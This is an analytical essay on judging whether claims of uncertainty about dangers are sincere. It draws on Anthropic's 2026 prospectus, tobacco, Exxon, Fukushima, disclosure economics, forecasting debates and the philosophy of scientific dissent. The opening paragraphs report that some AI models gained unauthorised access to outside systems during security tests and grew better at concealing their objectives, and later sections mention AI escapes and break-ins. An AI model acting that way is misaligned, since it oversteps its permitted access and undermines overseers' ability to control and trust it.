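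In its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. It also said that models had become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their safety might decline. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that, by the company's account, four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, though it had found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

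Anthropic's section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Length is a poor measure of candour, however, because the equivalent section from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose products are not expected to threaten civilisation, ran to 50,400 words. Lawyers add warnings to protect their clients. Anthropic's warnings may also attract customers, since, as Ortutay observes, the company courts businesses by emphasising how careful it is.

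Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic was with investors. Mills calls the prospectus "unusually candid". Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot", because it mentions the threat to humanity only briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI as an ordinary technical matter. If he is right, Anthropic's chief executive sounds more worried in his essays than the company does in the prospectus, where a misleading statement could bring a lawsuit. This would not show that either version is insincere, but it would suit both audiences, since readers of the essays may want a company that takes the danger seriously and investors want one that will still make money.

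Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus covers what could go wrong for shareholders but has little about everyone else, and argues that AI companies should have to publish a second one for the public. Saeri and colleagues propose something similar, a standard list of risks that every large company would have to report on, with additions for its industry and its role in developing AI. The warnings in Anthropic's existing prospectus will make it harder for shareholders to claim that the company hid the danger, but a person injured by one of its models could quote them to show that the company had foreseen it.

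## How to tell honest uncertainty from convenient uncertainty

A company can warn investors about a danger and later tell a court that nobody could have foreseen it. The wording of such claims rarely shows whether the speaker is sincere. In the eight cases, the best evidence came from sources such as company files, house purchases and forecasts that people wrote down before the event.

| Case | What the claimant said | What the evidence supports | How we know |
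|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Nobody has proved that smoking causes disease | Possibly sincere uncertainty in 1954; concealed knowledge by 1962 | Company chemists' reports, which lawsuits forced into the open |
| Oil | Science cannot yet determine the human role in warming | Concealed knowledge, though only from people who do not read journals | Exxon's own forecasts from 1977 onwards |
| Banks | Hardly anyone could have seen the crisis coming | Sincere uncertainty about house prices; concealed knowledge and some wilful ignorance about bad loans | Mortgage managers' home purchases; banks' checks on samples of loans |
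| Laboratory experiments | Participants did not know what their choice would cost someone else | Wilful ignorance in some, inattention in others | Experimenters varied what people gained by not knowing |
| Fukushima | TEPCO "could not possibly have imagined" the tsunami | Concealed knowledge of a warning, with some sincere doubt about its reliability | The 15.7-metre estimate of 2008, which TEPCO withheld from the regulator |
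| SB 1047 | There is too little evidence of catastrophic harm to justify the bill | Mostly sincere uncertainty, often from people with interests | Researchers had only begun to test for the danger |
| Probability of AI catastrophe | Nobody can estimate it well enough to guide policy | Sincere uncertainty | Narayanan and Kapoor sell no AI models and gave their reasons in full; estimates differ a hundredfold |
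| AI developers | A breach was "unprecedented"; a death followed "unforeseeable use" | Unsettled | Earlier escapes and OpenAI's own rules show that it had reason to expect such harms, but not what its managers believed |

Few of these organisations can be classed as simply honest or dishonest. Bankers could be honestly mistaken about house prices and dishonest about loans in the same week, and a cigarette maker that was sincere in 1954 may not have been sincere in 1962. Honesty therefore has to be assessed for a specific claim by a specific speaker on a specific date.

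The AI cases may also look more innocent than the tobacco case only because outsiders haven't seen the internal files. In 1970, an outsider who compared cigarette makers' public statements with the available evidence would have had strong suspicions but very little proof.

### What to infer from "we do not know"

Listeners usually have to judge a claim long before a court makes the claimant's files public. Economists have studied a simple version of this problem, in which a party can withhold bad news but cannot lie about it.

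Keeping quiet fails if everyone knows that the party is informed. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that the silent ones average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing theirs. That lowers the average of the remaining silent students to 2.45, so more of them reveal their grades, and so on down to the bottom of the class.

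Managers do keep quiet in practice, and *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offered two theories of why. In the one that became a standard model, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so those with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) uses a recent version in which an informed party can "feign ignorance".

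Suppose 100 companies each sell a different product, and half of the products are harmful. Eighty of the companies have tested theirs. Forty find that their product is safe and announce it, while the other 40 find harm and say "we do not know". The 20 that never tested also say "we do not know", and 10 of their products are harmful. Of the 60 companies that say this, 50 sell a harmful product, so hearing it from a company should raise our estimate of the chance that its product is harmful from 50% to 83%.

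If only 10 companies have tested, five announce good news and 95 say they do not know. Fifty of those 95 products are harmful, which is 53%, so the statement has told the listener almost nothing. In general, if h is the chance of harm before anyone speaks and q is the share of parties that are informed, the chance of harm after hearing "we do not know" is:

h / (1 − q(1 − h))

| Share of parties that have looked | Harm starts at 50% | Harm starts at 1% |
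|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 83% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 99% | 50% |

The inference therefore depends heavily on how likely the claimant was to have looked. RJ Reynolds employed chemists to analyse cigarette smoke, so its claims of ignorance in the 1960s belong near the bottom of the table. Smith doubts that the model fits companies' forecasts of their own earnings, because it is hard to see how a firm could know nothing useful about them. It fits drug trials better, since outsiders cannot tell when a company has the results.

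The figure of 83% assumes that informed companies never reveal bad news, but managers often do, perhaps to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits. If half of the 40 companies that found harm admitted it, only 40 companies would say "we do not know", and 30 of their products would be harmful, so the chance of harm would be 75%.

Penalties also change a company's incentive to disclose what it knows. In January 2015 the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Kartik and colleagues find that when others are also giving evidence, each party reveals more if hiding information is costly but less if revealing it is costly, even if the parties want opposite outcomes. A legislature that questions several companies may therefore learn less from each one unless it also punishes concealment. The model assumes that the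 companies act separately, but the tobacco companies deliberately coordinated after 1977.

These calculations fix the share of informed companies, but companies decide whether to test. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) finds that a party's options for misreporting affect what it chooses to learn. In the example of the 100 companies, a firm should always run a cheap test if it can announce a good result and hide a bad one without penalty. If hiding a result carries a heavy fine, not testing may be safer. A penalty for concealment can therefore encourage wilful ignorance unless the law also requires companies to test.

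Listeners do not always draw the inference they should under the model. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants with unfavourable information tended to withhold it. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, which the public seldom gets about disasters.

### Signs of sincerity, and how they mislead

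A listener who knows more about the claimant can judge sincerity better than a formula can. By Bayes' rule, a sign of sincerity is useful only if sincere speakers show it more often than insincere ones, so the best signs are hard to fake.

The mortgage managers' purchases of second homes in 2005 are strong evidence that they did not expect a crash, because those homes were expensive. Private records can be equally strong evidence. RJ Reynolds's own chemist, for example, contradicted what the company was telling the public. But judging companies by their records favours those that keep none. TEPCO's engineers were doing their job when they asked how high a wave could be, yet their records make TEPCO look worse than an operator that never asked.

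Listeners can also compare what a claimant tells different audiences. Cigarette makers told customers that it was unclear whether smoking caused disease, but told juries that everyone had always known it did. A similar comparison misled people about Exxon at first, because it set Exxon's research against advertisements placed by Mobil, then a separate company. Consistency isn't always reassuring either, because companies can agree on what to say, as the tobacco companies did.

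Uncertainty about a danger should make people less sure of the results of both acting and waiting. In 2000 Lee Raymond of ExxonMobil used it only as an argument against "drastic measures". Narayanan and Kapoor do something similar when they call the probability of AI catastrophe unknowable and then say that restrictions would probably raise it. They have no product to protect, and sincere people also reason this way, so one-sided reasoning is a poor guide to motive.

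Paying for research is a better sign of honest uncertainty than calling for it. The tobacco companies called for more research while their own committee avoided studying smoke. But Exxon would easily pass this test, because it paid its scientists to do excellent work on the climate, even though its executives disputed the conclusions.

The design of a study matters as much as who paid for it. *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) describes research on low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics that resembles human oestrogen. None of the industry-funded studies linked it to harm, and some used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* describes a 2001 case in which nearly all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified corn died within eight days. In his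 next experiment, the industry researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe.

Someone who says they are waiting for more evidence should be able to say what evidence they need. The tobacco companies never named a study that would satisfy them. TEPCO's Sakae Muto did name the assessment he doubted and who should examine it, yet one of his own engineers thought he was stalling. Listeners should therefore also ask for a deadline and ask what the claimant will do in the meantime.

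A claimant who really thinks a danger is negligible should be willing to accept liability for any damage. Citigroup kept $40 billion of highly rated mortgage securities, and a bank that knew what was coming would have sold them. But TEPCO was strictly liable and still put off its defences, and accepting liability costs a company little if it could never pay in full.

### Tetlock and Taleb on what forecasters can know

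The claim that nobody could have known about a danger is hard to maintain if outsiders predicted it accurately. Academic and government models forecast almost the same warming as Exxon's, so Exxon's scientists had not simply been lucky. The test works less well when the outsiders succeeded on a different kind of question. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that simple formulas did well in its tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. A forecaster who always predicted that nothing would happen would also do well on such questions, but would miss a disaster.

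Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped develop superforecasting, and Nassim Taleb have argued for years about how far a good forecasting record extends. In 2022 Taleb and two co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" for dealing with extreme events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that they had never meant it for that purpose. US intelligence agencies had sponsored tournaments on questions that would soon have answers and whose chances experts put between 10% and 90%. On more than 400 such questions, the superforecasting teams' error scores were 25% to 70% lower than their competitors'.

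They illustrate the value of this skill with rough, hypothetical figures based on earlier results. To catch half of all real threats, superforecasters would raise a false alarm in 16% of the cases where there was no threat, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Catching 99% of threats would raise those rates to 90% and 96%. Skill is therefore a large advantage only to someone who can tolerate missing some threats.

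Tetlock and colleagues also argue that decisions about precaution depend on probabilities, whether or not anyone states them. Taleb accepts that some warnings are frivolous. But to dismiss the warning that a particle accelerator will destroy the earth while preparing for a pandemic, a person has to judge the first much less likely. This is a good reply to anyone who says that a danger has no meaningful probability and then treats the probability as zero or high. Tetlock and colleagues concede that forecasting skill may shrink towards nothing as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly.

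Taleb's main objection is about size. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, point out that a forecaster who knows the chance of a loss above some threshold may know very little about the average loss. Let P(x) be the chance that the loss exceeds x. Counting only losses above a threshold K, the average loss is:

K × P(K) + the area under the curve P(x) for all x above K

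Forecasters in a yes-or-no tournament are tested only on P(K), and the second part can be far larger than the first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a war will kill more than 1,000 people. The first part is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 deaths. In a common kind of fat-tailed distribution, P(x) falls in proportion to 1/x^α, where a lower α means a fatter tail. The total is then the first part multiplied by α/(α − 1):

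| Tail setting α | Average deaths, counting only wars above 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 150 |
| 2 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 1,100 |
| 1 or less | infinite |

The forecaster's 10% is equally correct in every row. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for both wars and pandemics. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite, but it depends mostly on catastrophes for which no forecaster has a track record.

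How precise a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. A flood above 10 metres was almost certain to disable the power supply at Fukushima, so a good forecast of whether one would happen would have been enough to justify waterproofing the equipment. An engineer designing a seawall would also have needed to know how much higher the water might come.

Each side also questioned the other's interests. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to publish the results of his investment strategies for extreme events. Taleb, who is affiliated with Universa Investments, answered that one trading record cannot test a mathematical claim. He was right, but he and his co-authors then asked why superforecasters were not rich, which is no better an argument than the challenge to Taleb.

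A forecaster's record is most informative about new forecasts on the same subject. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts*, a study of predictions spanning up to 25 years, found that specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Nobody has a comparable record on AI catastrophe.

### The dispute over harmful dissent

Philosophers of science have tried to turn signs like these into general criteria. They ask when dissent, meaning objections to a widely held conclusion, hinders knowledge instead of helping it.

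An interest in the result is not enough, according to Biddle and Leuschner. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, once offered $10,000 to scientists who produced results contradicting a report by the UN's climate panel. This sounds corrupt, but scientists often set out to obtain a particular result, and a wish for fame or money can lead them to try approaches that others neglect. It is also very difficult to prove what motivates anyone. They therefore propose four conditions. Dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to knowledge if all of these hold:

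- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

The third condition concerns inductive risk. Testing bisphenol A on an insensitive strain of rat makes a false alarm less likely, which protects manufacturers, but it also makes researchers more likely to miss a real danger, which harms everyone else.

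Severe consequences matter because they give people a reason to use bad research to attack scientists. Someone who published a poor paper denying Einstein's account of simultaneity would waste little of anyone's time. But after two critics published flawed attacks on a well-known graph of past temperatures, a US congressman demanded that its lead author, Michael Mann, hand over his funding sources, computer code and research history. Mann had to find lawyers when he would have preferred to do research.

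The tobacco companies' campaign meets all four conditions. The conditions apply only where research disputes an established hypothesis, so they don't cover several of the other cases. TEPCO published no dissenting study, and in 2024 scientists had established too little about AI-assisted weapons for Lofgren's letter to count as dissent.

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any criteria like Biddle and Leuschner's can work. As Miller reports their argument, the conditions miss some of the clearest cases, such as people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or spread fear of childhood vaccines, because these people act against the interests of drug companies. Biddle and Leuschner can answer that they offered sufficient conditions and never claimed to cover every case. The other part of the objection, that scientists often disagree about whether someone has broken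 a standard, is harder to answer. One group may discard data as noise that another group regards as a signal.

The criteria could also exclude honest people. In a review of de Melo-Martín and Intemann's book *The Fight against Doubt*, Furman gives the example of Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry. A rule against financial interests would exclude him along with industry's hired sceptics. In an earlier article, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann call it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to policy.

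Michael Siegel, a researcher who had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, criticised anti-smoking groups for exaggerating some dangers of secondhand smoke. According to his own account, *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects of secondhand smoke exposure?*, fellow campaigners accused him of taking tobacco money, and a discussion list on tobacco policy expelled him. They had learned from experience to suspect anyone who questioned the evidence, so they suspected him even though he was an ally.

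Miller tries to repair the criteria by asking whether a legitimate process produced the dissent, whether the risks of error fall fairly, and whether the standard of evidence leaves every result possible. The last question is the most useful because anyone can check, for example, whether a study stopped the day before the insects died. Fairness is a weaker guide because a conclusion can have unfair effects and still be true. The two sides may also disagree about what is dangerous. AIDS deniers, for example, said that the treatment was causing the illness. In such cases, Miller would rely on the view that is more likely to be based on knowledge, but to identify that view, the listener must return to the original scientific question.

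De Melo-Martín and Intemann would put more effort into making science trustworthy, because people who trust scientists can tolerate a lot of bad dissent. Furman thinks they underestimate the difficulty, since outsiders often need technical training even to notice where a scientist has made a value judgement. The objection is convincing against using criteria to decide who may speak, but much weaker against using them to decide what to check. If a study used an insensitive strain of rat, there is good reason to repeat it with a more sensitive one, which can be done without silencing anyone and whatever the first researchers intended.

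### Two claims about AI

The investor Martin Casado argued that new rules should wait until people understand the marginal risks of AI. Nothing public suggests that he privately believed otherwise, and his firm has kept to the same position since. He also named the quantity he wanted people to understand.

He does worse on other points. He doesn't say clearly when his condition for new rules would be met. By calling AI safe in the meantime, he applied the uncertainty to the case for rules but not to his own claim of safety. His firm wants the law to pursue people who misuse AI, which would leave less of the cost with the developers it invests in. A legislator could reasonably ignore his conclusion about safety, keep his question about marginal risk, and ask him to attach a number and a date to his condition.

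The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that their most advanced models were dangerous enough to need regulation. The break-ins that both companies had disclosed support their claim about the danger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also put a date on his warning about AI agents taking over the internet, so people can check it.

However, the case for restriction needs more than evidence of danger, because rules can backfire. Uncertainty about their effects should count against them, just as uncertainty about AI counts against continuing to develop it. Large developers can also afford audits and licences more easily than small rivals can, so they can look sincere at little expense by asking for them. Supporting strict liability for their own models, and setting aside enough money to pay claims, would be more persuasive.

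The disclosure model adds a reason to treat the two sides differently. An investor who says that nobody understands the marginal risks has probably not run the tests, so the claim should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. A developer that tests its models every month is much more likely to know the risks. If it made the same claim, listeners should worry more, unless it had a record of publishing results that hurt it.
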